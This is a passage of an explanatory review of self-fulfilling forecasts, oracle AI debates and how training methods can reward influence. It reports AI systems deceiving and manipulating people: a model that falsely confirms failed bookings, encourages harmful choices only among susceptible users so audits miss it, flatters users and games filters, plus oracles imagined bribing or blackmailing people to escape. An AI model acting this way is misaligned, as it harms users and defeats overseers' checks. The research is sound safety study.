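Another idea comes from machine learning, where a firm can add a penalty to the loss to keep its stable and optimal models close together. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this for forecasts because a scoring rule with such a penalty is no longer proper. The forecaster would report something other than her true belief even when she had no influence on the outcome.

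Boeken and colleagues prove a further impossibility result for forecasts that may affect events in any way, and suggest directly estimating the gap between the forecast p and the true probability q. For a yes-or-no event, two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ under the same forecast would be enough, because (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − q)² on average. This removes the uncertainty term, so the forecaster no longer gains by making the event more predictable. But the method needs repeated outcomes, which are rarely available for events like a bank failure.

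### Advice that informs a decision

Many forecasts influence events because someone uses them to choose between options. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a manager can carry out one of two projects, A with a 50% chance of success and B with a 25% chance. She asks an adviser for both probabilities, carries out the project with the higher forecast, and pays him by the logarithmic score of his forecast for that project.

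If the adviser honestly reports that A has a 50% chance of success and B a 25% chance, the decision maker picks A, and the adviser's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. If he says that A has a 20% chance and is honest about B, she picks B, and his expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or −0.562. He therefore prefers that she pick B, whose outcome is more predictable only because it is likely to fail.

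The adviser's forecast for B is exactly right, so his record will look perfect. Nobody will discover his lie about A because A is never carried out. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule does not keep an adviser truthful because only one decision is made, so only one of his forecasts can be compared with an outcome.

Asking for a separate forecast for each option does solve a different problem, as Boeken and colleagues show with an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing prevents the cases, so no single forecast can be correct. A pair of forecasts can be correct if one predicts many cases without distancing and the other predicts few with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only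 if all of its influence passes through whatever the forecast is conditional on, here the officials' decision. The adviser with two projects also had a correct pair to report, but reporting it was not in his interest.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make the adviser honest about the best option in every case. The same problem affects decision markets, where traders bet on what would follow from each option and the prices determine the choice. As *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises the result, a fully informed trader with no interest of her own in the decision can gain by steering the market to a worse option.

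Chen and colleagues solve this problem by having the manager choose partly at random. Suppose she commits to taking the project that looks better with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%. She then divides the adviser's score by the probability of the choice she made, the same weighting that corrects crime counts for uneven patrols. His expected payment is the sum of his scores on both projects, whichever one she favours. He now expects −1.26 if he reports honestly and −1.48 if he lies about A.

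In exchange, the manager accepts a lower chance of success, 47.5% instead of 50%. Hudson objects that few people could commit to taking a very bad option at random, or would know their exact probability of doing so. If the manager makes that probability tiny, the adviser's payments on those rare occasions become enormous.

The manager could instead pay by results, as Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020. If the adviser earns $1 when the project he recommends succeeds, he will recommend A. The payment rule then no longer has to treat success and failure alike. This works only if she can put a value on every possible outcome, which Hudson considers difficult in general. It may also fail if the outcome changes what she values or her ability to report her values honestly. She also learns less, because she can get the adviser to report truthfully only the expected value of the option he recommends,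 as *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) notes.

Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score to such a payment also rewards a correct probability. If the manager pays the adviser a quadratic score plus a bonus of 1 for success, an adviser who is honest about the chosen project expects 1 + q², which is 1.25 for A and 1.06 for B. The same rule made a forecaster prefer the highest fixed point, which would be dangerous in a forecast of bank runs. Here it gives the adviser the same preference as the manager. Hudson instead proposes keeping a symmetric rule and scoring several advisers against one another.

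### What the forecaster has to know

These results describe a forecaster who knows f and chooses the forecast with the highest expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the person paying her does not know f, because someone who knew f could work out the truth from any forecast, honest or not.

Her forecast depends on the influence she believes she has. If she thinks the chance of heads rises by a quarter of a point for each point she adds to her forecast, but her forecast actually has no effect, she will still announce 90%, and the coin will land heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who has influence but doesn't know it will report her belief, and if she keeps correcting it as results come in, she will behave like a firm that retrains its model.

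A forecaster, like a bank choosing between models, may not know how people would react to a forecast that nobody has published. A version of the newspaper's system that made only small changes and kept those that raised its expected score would end at 3.1% if it started below about 52%, and at 100% if it started above. A version that only corrected its errors would settle at 10% from any start below 60%. From a start between about 52% and 60%, the first version would therefore move towards a run and the second away from one.

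The calculations also assume that she cares only about her average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reviews how risk aversion distorts forecasters' reports. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 50% earns 0.75 whatever happens. This appeals to anyone who prefers a sure payment, so risk aversion partly offsets the incentive to make extreme forecasts. A sponsor who knows how risk-averse the forecaster is can adjust the payments to restore honesty, at least when she cannot influence the outcome.

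An expert may also want a particular decision for reasons unrelated to her score, as *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) analyses. A consultant who would win the contract for project B has a motive to understate project A's prospects under any scoring rule. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* examines a related case, in which an agent is rewarded for the task itself and may act without approval only if it reports enough confidence. Weighting the scores as Chen and colleagues do cannot correct for a stake outside the score.

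Oesterheld and colleagues assume that somebody can establish objectively what happened. A forecaster who could alter the record, as someone may have done at the airport in Paris, would have the same incentive to do that as to change the outcome itself.

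## The argument that a question-answering AI would steer events

The forecasters in the last section knew how their readers would react and chose whichever forecast had the best expected score. Several researchers have argued that a capable AI system would do the same, even if it could only answer questions. Their argument matters because limiting a system to answering questions is an old proposal for making advanced AI safe.

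### Oracles and tools

An AI that would be far more intelligent than people but could only answer their questions is usually called an oracle AI. The *Oracle AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all at Oxford, examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box*. They discussed how to measure the system's accuracy, which questions would be safe to ask, and how to isolate the machine physically, which is known as boxing. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, because the people reading its answers could open even a perfect box. An oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail them, or give answers whose side effects eventually led to its release.

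Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a different proposal the same year. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a small non-profit that worked on making a future superhuman AI friendly to people. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent, which acts to achieve goals, and ignored the possibility that it could be a tool. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide.

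An agent and a tool can begin with the same calculation of which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software, and Karnofsky expected the same to be true of a very intelligent system. He distinguished his tool from an oracle, which he understood to be an agent that people either trap in a box or design to want to answer helpfully. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, because it has no wants.

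Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied that the display step is harder than it looks. A chess computer's reason for a move may be a search through billions of positions, which no person could follow. A very intelligent system would therefore have to choose what to tell the user, and its programmers would have to specify what makes one explanation better than another.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system answers that he will certainly die soon, and in despair he kills himself. The answer is accurate, and his death gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the programmers instead rewarded outcomes the user would consider good, the system might tell him something false because believing it would lead to such an outcome.

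The example does not apply to Google Maps, which displays every route in the same fixed format and does not choose the format for its effect on the driver. Karnofsky's argument is strong for such systems but weaker for a system that composes its own text, because that system must choose what to write, and its criterion for choosing may depend on how the reader responds.

### The argument in steps

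The claim that such a system would steer events rests on four premises and a conclusion:

1. People read the system's answer.
2. Reading the answer changes what they do, which changes the outcome that the answer describes.
3. The system's model of the world includes this effect.
4. The system gives the answer with the best expected score, counting this effect.
5. The system therefore selects its answers partly for what they will cause.

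The newspaper's bank-run forecaster shows why the argument needs both step 3 and step 4. Suppose the chance of a run would be 20% if the newspaper printed nothing. A system that ignored its own effect would print 20%, which would mildly reassure readers and lower the true probability to about 16%. A system that knew its effect, and only had to print a forecast that would prove correct, would print 10%, 60% or 90%. Only a system that also compared the resulting scores would print 100%, the highest-scoring forecast.

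Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Karnofsky denies step 4 because his tool's score ranks the options, not the effects of displaying them. John Maxwell, a LessWrong contributor, doubts step 3 and thinks a predictor would not, by default, treat its own answers as special in its model of the world. Armstrong accepts the argument in principle but doubts that step 2 matters much for most ordinary questions. Some designers would instead make step 1 false by hiding certain answers until the outcome is known.

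### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019, Abram Demski, an AI researcher, turned the argument into a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A start-up is building a machine to forecast everything from the weather to politics, and expects every home to have one. An intern warns the founder that the forecasts will shape events and that several different forecasts could each come true, so the machine needs some way of choosing between them. The intern wants it to choose the one that leads to the best future.

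The founder refuses, because customers would never trust a machine that chose their future according to values a company had built into it. Instead, the machine will give whichever answer has the lowest expected error. The founder regards this rule as neutral, but it is step 4 of the argument. The intern at first imagines that the machine would favour calm markets and moderate politicians, then realises that other futures might be easier to forecast. A forecast that ruined an erratic company would remove a source of surprises, and an oppressive society might be more predictable than a free one.

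An engineer tells the intern that this misunderstands optimisation. The machine is not trying to accomplish anything, the engineer says, and an algorithm adjusts it after each error so that it makes fewer errors over time. The intern replies that the adjustments still produce a strategy for answering questions, and that the strategy might include manipulating users. For instance, if people ask the machine which groceries they will use next week, its answer will largely determine what they buy.

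The engineer's spouse, an economist, compares the machine's possible strategies to politicians. A politician who accepts poor results now for good results after the next election will lose that election to a rival who does not. Similarly, a strategy that made more errors today to make people more predictable next year would lose to one that forecast well today. This is a good reason to doubt that training would produce long-term manipulation, but it does not help with the founder's original problem. Choosing one self-fulfilling forecast over another does not reduce accuracy today, so competition between strategies does not eliminate that behavior. Near the end of the story, the machine influences people's personalities in a way that somewhat reduces its immediate accuracy, which the economist's argument seems to rule out.

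John Maxwell (2019) defended the story's engineer in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offering money to the first reader who could explain clearly how a predictor with no special awareness of itself might go wrong. Demski answered that a predictor can reach a self-fulfilling forecast without looking for one. For example, if a man often asks the machine what he is going to do, and tends to do what it predicts, his behaviour becomes a little more regular. The machine learns the pattern and predicts it more firmly, which makes him more regular still, until they reach a fixed point that neither was searching for.

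### Armstrong's perverse donor

Armstrong argued in 2019 that self-confirming predictions, his term for correct public forecasts, can be arbitrarily bad. His *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict how much he will give, then writes a new cheque for £1 less than the prediction. He cannot give less than nothing, so the only accurate prediction is £0. If he instead added £1, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction would be £2,000,000.

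Neither result depends on the amount of the original cheque or on whether he changes the prediction by £100 or by a penny. If he could also fine the charity, the only accurate prediction would be the largest possible fine. Allowing an error of £1 does not help, because every prediction from £0 to £2,000,000 would then count as accurate.

The example works because the donor changes his gift by a pound for every pound the prediction changes. If he moved only a fraction s of the way from his original plan to the prediction and then subtracted £1, the self-confirming prediction would be 1/(1 − s) pounds below his plan. That is £2 if he moves halfway and £1,000 if he moves 99.9% of the way. For the charity to lose the whole million, he would have to move 99.9999% of the way. The Mexican credit card trial implied that s was about a twelfth, in which case the charity would lose £1.09.

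Armstrong himself finds the donor implausible, because real donors give for their own reasons and cannot give more than they have. Public predictions sometimes decide political events, but usually ones that could already have gone either way. He expects much larger effects when a prediction suggests a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company with profits of $100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If it predicts zero, he may conclude that disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the prediction correct. If it predicts ten million, he may look for a project that could earn that much, put all his money into it and succeed. A prediction of $100,000 would presumably come true as well, since he would carry on as before.

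His strangest example is a predicted profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Splitting the digits into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and converting each number to its letter of the alphabet gives SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns him exactly that amount. The AI need not be malicious, because it has only found a number that would come true if announced. But to find it, the AI would have to foresee that the owner would decode the number and succeed in building a machine that earned exactly that profit.

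Armstrong thinks that a system which had only made ordinary stock market forecasts would be unlikely to come up with anything of the kind. He is more worried about gradual learning. Ordinary forecasts already change people's behaviour slightly, so a system could learn which ones are most self-fulfilling and slowly become skilled at influencing its readers. He expects that predicting zero profit, which would lead shareholders to close the company, could become quite standard.

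### Three separate worries

Demski's and Armstrong's stories involve different dangers, which need different assumptions about the system.

The system may have to choose among several forecasts that would each come true, as with the owner and his profits. Even an honest system with no preference about the result decides what happens to the company, and choosing at random only makes the result random. A system can also steer events when it has no model of its own influence. Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment on Maxwell's post, described a system that predicts either A or B each time. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The system treats A as having a fixed frequency, estimates that frequency from past results and predicts A that often. If it begins by always predicting A and refits itself to each new batch of results, it predicts A 99% of the time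 in the next round, 98% in the round after that and 37% after 100 rounds. Eventually it predicts only B, and this happens without steps 3 and 4.

Alternatively, the system may make the world easier to predict. This requires some way of favouring answers that lead to better scores, but it does not require several self-consistent forecasts to choose from. As the last section showed, a forecaster can gain by exaggerating even when only one forecast would be correct. The intern's fear of a predictable but oppressive society is an extreme version of this. Such a system aims only for accuracy, and the damage comes from changing the world to achieve it.

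Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described in 2012 the danger that the system could use its answers to pursue another goal, such as its own release. Only this worry requires the system to have a goal beyond accuracy. A system with such a goal might give a forecast that was wrong and scored poorly if that forecast would get it released.

A predictor might acquire such a goal without anybody intending it. Kosoy suggested that a very powerful predictor could consider a hypothesis that itself describes an intelligent agent. That agent could make correct predictions until the predictor relied on it, and then make one designed to have irreversible effects. Another commenter imagined a predictor that comes to see itself, from the outside, as a box that makes self-fulfilling forecasts which maximise the number of paperclips. When a user asks how likely his digital records are to survive for a century,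 the predictor works out what such a box would say and gives that answer. The box would give the lowest probability that would prove accurate once stated, because people who distrust digital storage use more paper and paperclips. The example is consistent, but it does not explain why the predictor would come to believe this about itself.

### Would a real system select answers this way?

Maxwell argued that machine-learning systems treat data about themselves like any other data. A predictor's data might show that a machine on somebody's desk makes accurate forecasts, but the predictor would not treat that machine as itself. To predict the machine's next answer, it would have to simulate the machine, which would be simulating itself, and so on without end. In practice it would rely on a rough description of the machine's record, so it would have no detailed account of how each possible answer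 would change the world.

Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. He argued that a predictor that needs a model of its own reasoning already has that reasoning available, so the simplest design uses the same mechanism to reason and to model its reasoning, and the predictor would then in effect recognise itself. Maxwell answered that a system can easily predict its own outputs without being aware of itself as an entity. They did not settle the question, and argument alone seems unlikely to settle it.

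Maxwell conceded in his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, that a system blind to itself can still arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast. A predictor might believe that some machine's forecasts always come true, whether or not it knows that the machine is itself. If it revises its picture of the future until all the parts agree, it will keep changing the forecast it expects from the machine until that forecast matches its own consequences. Repeated use can have the same effect. If the newspaper asks for a new forecast after each publication, and the system predicts how readers will respond to its last one, its answers will move towards 10% or 90%, like those of a forecaster that only corrects its errors. Blindness to itself still makes a system less likely to choose answers for their effects.

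Influence may also be too weak to be worth exploiting. If the self-fulfilling coin had only the influence measured in Mexico, a twelfth of a point, the best forecast would have an average loss of 0.2020, compared with 0.2024 for the correct one. A system learning by trial and error would need about two million forecasts of each kind to distinguish this advantage from chance. Other systems can have more influence than a loan forecast, however. A system that writes long answers, or that millions of people consult, has more ways to change what people do, and even a single number could lead Armstrong's company owner to ruin himself.

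Maxwell also argues that a system may never have learned to consider consequences. Training on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes rewards a good fit to those outcomes, which no answer can change. Lukas Finnveden agreed that a system trained this way and then frozen would probably not seek out self-fulfilling forecasts. But he had in mind a system that forecasts the real future and is adjusted according to what happens next. He thought such training would favour versions that took their own influence into account, even if the developers believed they were only teaching the system to predict. Maxwell replied that this was closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, and was not the design he meant to defend. Much of their disagreement was therefore about which kind of training to expect.

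Some people think that how a sufficiently capable system is trained would not matter, because it could work out that self-fulfilling forecasts exist without ever encountering one. In one commenter's scenario, a system that has to continue a piece of text considers whether a hostile AI has taken over and filled the solar system with continuations that corrupt any system that reads them. Under that hypothesis, such continuations would be the most common kind, so the system produces one, is corrupted by it and carries out the takeover it had considered. Another commenter found this far-fetched and thought AI agents were a more serious concern.

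The general point does not depend on that scenario. A system that knows enough about economics and psychology to forecast a bank run could probably also infer that publishing the forecast affects depositors. This would establish step 3, that the system knows its answers have effects, but not step 4, that it chooses answers by the scores they lead to. An economist who knows that a gloomy forecast can deepen a recession need not publish one to improve his record. The system would still face the choice between 10%, 60% and 90%, since it would know that any of the three would come true. It would steer towards the highest score only if something in its training or design had made it choose between answers by their scores.

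## Which kinds of training reward influence

Training repeatedly changes a system's parameters in directions that should improve its score. A system will learn to choose answers for their effects only if those effects affect the data used for the updates and the updates credit them to the answers. Methods of training predictors differ on both points, and the table orders five of them by how exposed they are to this kind of learning.

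| Training set-up | Can an effect of the answer reach the update? | Result it tends towards |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a fixed archive | No | The best fit to the archive |
| Forecasting past questions with settled answers | No | Honest forecasts, as if nobody would read them |
| Retraining on data gathered after release | Yes, but the update treats the data as given | The stable model |
| Reinforcement learning over long interactions | Yes, and the update credits the answer | The optimal model, scored over the whole interaction |
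| Choosing between models by live results | Yes, for as long as the trial lasts | The best-scoring model among those tried |

### Fitting a fixed archive

Developers first train a language model to predict each word in a large collection of existing text from the words before it. The model's predictions cannot change that text, so it can lower its loss only by learning to predict the text better, and the stable model and the optimal model are the same.

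The model may still learn that forecasts have effects. If the archive contains many reports of bank runs that followed gloomy forecasts, the model will come to predict runs after gloomy forecasts. But nothing in the training rewards it for using this knowledge to influence events. When asked for the chance of a run, it will tend to give the answer that people writing similar texts would have given. If those people exaggerated, the model will too, because it imitates them.

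This gives some reassurance about the system's behaviour in use, but no guarantee, because, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, a trained model may pursue a different objective in new situations even if its training gave it the right incentives. Archives also change between generations of models, since recent text includes what earlier models wrote and how people reacted to it. A developer who builds a new model every year from a fresh archive is therefore in effect retraining very slowly.

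Forecasts about AI can also fulfil themselves through training data. A model trained on thousands of documents predicting that AI systems will deceive people may learn that AI systems behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on text containing different amounts of discussion about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against people's intentions, made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects without removing them. The models were small by commercial standards, and choosing an action in a written scenario is not the same as taking it. Such documents can influence a model even though their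 writers gain nothing when their predictions come true and so have no incentive to steer it.

### Questions whose answers are already settled

A developer can also ask a model about events, such as last year's election, that happened after its archive ends but before training, and score its probabilities against the known outcomes. The model's forecasts can't change these outcomes, so a proper scoring rule rewards it for reporting its actual beliefs. This holds even if the developer trains by trial and error, rewarding whichever forecasts score well.

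The model can still score well without forecasting. Many systems search the web before they answer, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that even a search restricted to earlier dates can return pages that reveal what happened later. A model trained with such a leak learns to look for the answer instead of predicting it.

Training on questions whose outcomes are already known teaches a model to forecast events that its own forecasts did not affect. When people begin to act on its forecasts, the model is like a firm that fits one model and never retrains it. In the self-fulfilling coin example, it would forecast a 70% chance of heads, and the coin would land heads 75% of the time.

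The safety of this set-up depends on the questions being about the past. If the developer runs out of past questions, it might switch to live ones, publishing each forecast and scoring it when the outcome is known. The training program can stay the same, but the outcomes now come after the forecasts and can depend on them. What the training then rewards depends on how it calculates its updates.

### Retraining and the stop-gradient

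Most machine learning uses gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast influences its outcome, the result depends on what the calculation holds fixed.

Let f(p) again be the probability of the event after a forecast of p. The average squared loss is p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p). If the calculation treats f(p) as a constant, the slope of the loss is

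2[p − f(p)],

which is zero only when the forecast is honest. If the calculation allows f(p) to change with the forecast, the slope is

2[p − f(p)] + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The extra term is the effect of steering. Programmers can remove it with an instruction called a stop-gradient, which uses a quantity's value but treats it as fixed.

Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has an implicit stop-gradient. Each outcome is recorded as a 1 or a 0, such as 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. The gradient measures how the loss would change if the forecast were slightly higher and the recorded outcome stayed the same, so it does not account for the chance that a higher forecast would have turned a repayment into a default.

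When the self-fulfilling coin's forecast is at its optimum of 90%, the coin lands heads 80% of the time. Each heads raises the forecast in proportion to the error of 0.1, and each tails lowers it in proportion to the error of 0.9. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the upward updates are proportional to 0.08 and the downward updates to 0.18, so the forecast falls on average. The updates balance at 76.7%, the stable forecast. Gradient training on live outcomes is therefore a gradual form of retraining, and when it converges, it reaches a forecast that is correct once published. If there are several such forecasts, which one it reaches depends on where training starts, not on how well each one scores.

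Trial and error gives a different result on the same coin with the same scoring rule. A method called policy gradients tries various forecasts and makes the ones that scored well more likely. It needs no formula for how the coin responds to a forecast, because the scores already reflect that response. Forecasts of 90% have an average loss of 0.170 and forecasts of 76.7% have 0.179, so the method comes to favour 90%. It learns this slowly because chance variation in the scores is much larger than the difference. It would take nearly 8,000 forecasts of each kind for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Q-learning, which estimates the average score of each possible forecast and picks the highest, also ends at the optimal forecast if it tries them all often enough. For the newspaper's bank-run system, the optimal forecast is that a run is certain.

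The same distinction appears when an evaluator judges a forecaster by its regret, the gap between its total score and a rival's. If the evaluator scores the rival on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's announcements, the forecaster's average regret vanishes exactly when its average error does, provided its influence is continuous and its scores are bounded. This can happen even if the forecaster keeps switching between several correct forecasts. If the evaluator instead scores the rival on the outcomes that the rival's forecasts would have caused, only a forecaster who approaches the optimal forecast has no regret.

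The rival must also not know the results in advance. Under a symmetric scoring rule, a rival with hindsight would get the same perfect score every time, so minimising regret against it would amount to maximising one's own score. That would restore the incentive to steer the results.

Retraining with a stop-gradient can still do harm, because the stop-gradient removes only the credit for influence. The hospital's stable model, for example, went on predicting deaths that its own forecasts had caused. But as long as nothing else in the process rewards influence, a stop-gradient prevents training from favoring one self-fulfilling forecast over another because it scores better.

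### Reinforcement learning over long interactions

In reinforcement learning, the reward can cover many steps. An action that changes a person early on can then increase later reward, and training reinforces the action for it. Retraining is myopic if it scores each answer only on its immediate result.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on a simulated recommender. Each user's preferences were represented by a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, the recommender offered a selection of items and the user chose one. Users' preferences shifted towards the items they expected to be offered. The researchers also made users choose less randomly when their preferences lay near certain directions, so a recommender could get more engagement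 by shifting their preferences there.

The long-horizon recommender, which was trained over the whole interaction, achieved an engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the myopic one. The same items, valued by the preferences users started with, scored 1.99 for the myopic recommender and −0.08 for the long-horizon one. With the preferences users would have developed if the items had been random, the scores were 2.01 and −1.09. The extra engagement therefore came from changing what people liked. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though much less.

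Adding both measures to the training reward lowered the long-horizon recommender's engagement to 5.28, slightly below the myopic one's, but raised its scores on the two measures to 6.21 and 4.57. A company cannot observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. This model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one, the long-horizon recommender trained without the two measures. It estimated that recommender's score on users' original preferences at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08.

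The users are simulated, and the researchers deliberately built an environment in which shifting users' preferences increases reward. The simulation shows that reinforcement learning will find such an opportunity when it exists, but not how often real recommenders have one or whether real tastes are as easy to change.

### Models trained on user ratings

A system can influence a rating more directly than the outcome of a forecast, because the person giving the rating has just read its answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made answers like the approved ones more likely and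 answers like the rejected ones less likely before the next round.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage those who wanted encouragement. In another, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. Here the model was mostly learning, in the performative prediction sense, because it found out which answers people already liked.

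The other two settings involved steering. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings later in the conversation, so the model was rewarded for changing what they did. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic. In the last setting, users asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which users could not check before rating it. The false claim improved the ratings, but users still had no ticket.

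In a further experiment on the therapist, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from background details and treated everyone else properly, so a random sample of its conversations would have shown almost nothing wrong. With so few susceptible users, the trained model also scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

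The remedies had mixed results. Mixing in standard safety data, even as three quarters of the training examples, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they should travel in such weather. The filter removed the behaviour that was easy to recognise but left the reward for avoiding complaints in place.

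All the users were simulated, which is the main weakness of this evidence. The researchers argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of real people give such feedback. The conversations were also short. Runs of up to ten steps were unstable and produced no more harm than runs of one or two. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective.

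Later simulations gave similar results. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

A system can also adapt to feedback after training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that writes social media posts to attract attention. The model can read its earlier posts and how they did, then write more provocative ones. In the experiments, engagement and toxicity rose together over successive rewrites. The model adapted through the text it read while its parameters stayed the same, so a training method that withholds credit for influence would not prevent this.

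### Choosing between models by live results

Developers usually build several versions of a system and keep the one that works best. If they judge by results after release, this selection acts as an extra layer of training that can reward influence, even if the training of each version did not. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that releasing predictive models can be described as reinforcement learning, in which each model is an action and its loss after release determines the reward.

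Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of such an extra layer in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They distinguish between an incentive being present, meaning that influencing the data would improve the score, and being revealed to a learner, meaning that the learner would come to act on it with enough capacity and experience. An incentive can be present for years and stay hidden until someone changes the training method.

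The researchers added a layer of population-based training. Many learners train side by side, and at regular intervals the program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. The researchers put these learners into two very simple environments, which they call unit tests.

In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each zero on average, so the best forecast is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is no longer random in the next round and becomes easier to predict. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the present loss. In the other test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating now, but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 a round, while always cooperating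 averages 0. The learner is meant to consider only the present reward, so it should defect.

Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training often failed them, especially with large populations and short intervals between replacements. The learners were still trained only to maximize their current scores, but the program copied those whose earlier sacrifices were now raising their scores. This qualifies the economist's argument in Demski's story that strategies that sacrifice accuracy now to make the future more predictable lose to those that forecast well today. A learner that stays in the environment it has shaped can benefit from the change before the next selection.

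Population-based training failed even when selection took place after every step, which left no time for cooperation to bring a later benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be in a good position and selection on its current score favours it. To check this, they used Q-learning with no extra layer and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs it still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, so a myopic objective does not guarantee myopic behaviour. Most of its defections came after other defections and earned little, and it attributed the low reward to defecting rather than to the bad position it was already in.

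The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner makes a sacrifice, the benefit goes to a rival, the next learner in that copy. Context swapping brought the results of both tests back to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where cooperation still reached 20%.

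Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and showing them things they disliked made them less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. At accuracies below 60%, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so only the stronger recommenders seemed to benefit from influence. Context swapping did not work here. The researchers had built the drift into the environment, and ordinary training also produced some of it, so the experiment shows only that population-based training increased it.

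In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small live trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. The trial was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery makes people like them more.

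Live selection comes last in the table because it can reward any effect that shows up during the trial, including effects on people that take months. But it is weak, because a developer who picks the best of ten versions can only choose among behaviours those versions already have, while reinforcement learning may adjust a model millions of times. Selection becomes much stronger when a program repeats it automatically, as population-based training does.

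### AI forecasters, tools and money

Language models now forecast elections, wars and prices. A typical system searches for news, reasons about it, produces several estimates and combines them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write questions from news articles, then trained a small model by reinforcement learning to answer them. The background information came from a stored collection of news instead of the live web, to keep later events out. The trained 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial ones. Its training belongs in the second row of the table, because every answer was settled before the model made a forecast.

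The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with people on unresolved questions. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted squared error of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people chosen for their exceptional records. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Models released since that report are considerably more capable, so the gap it found is probably out of date.

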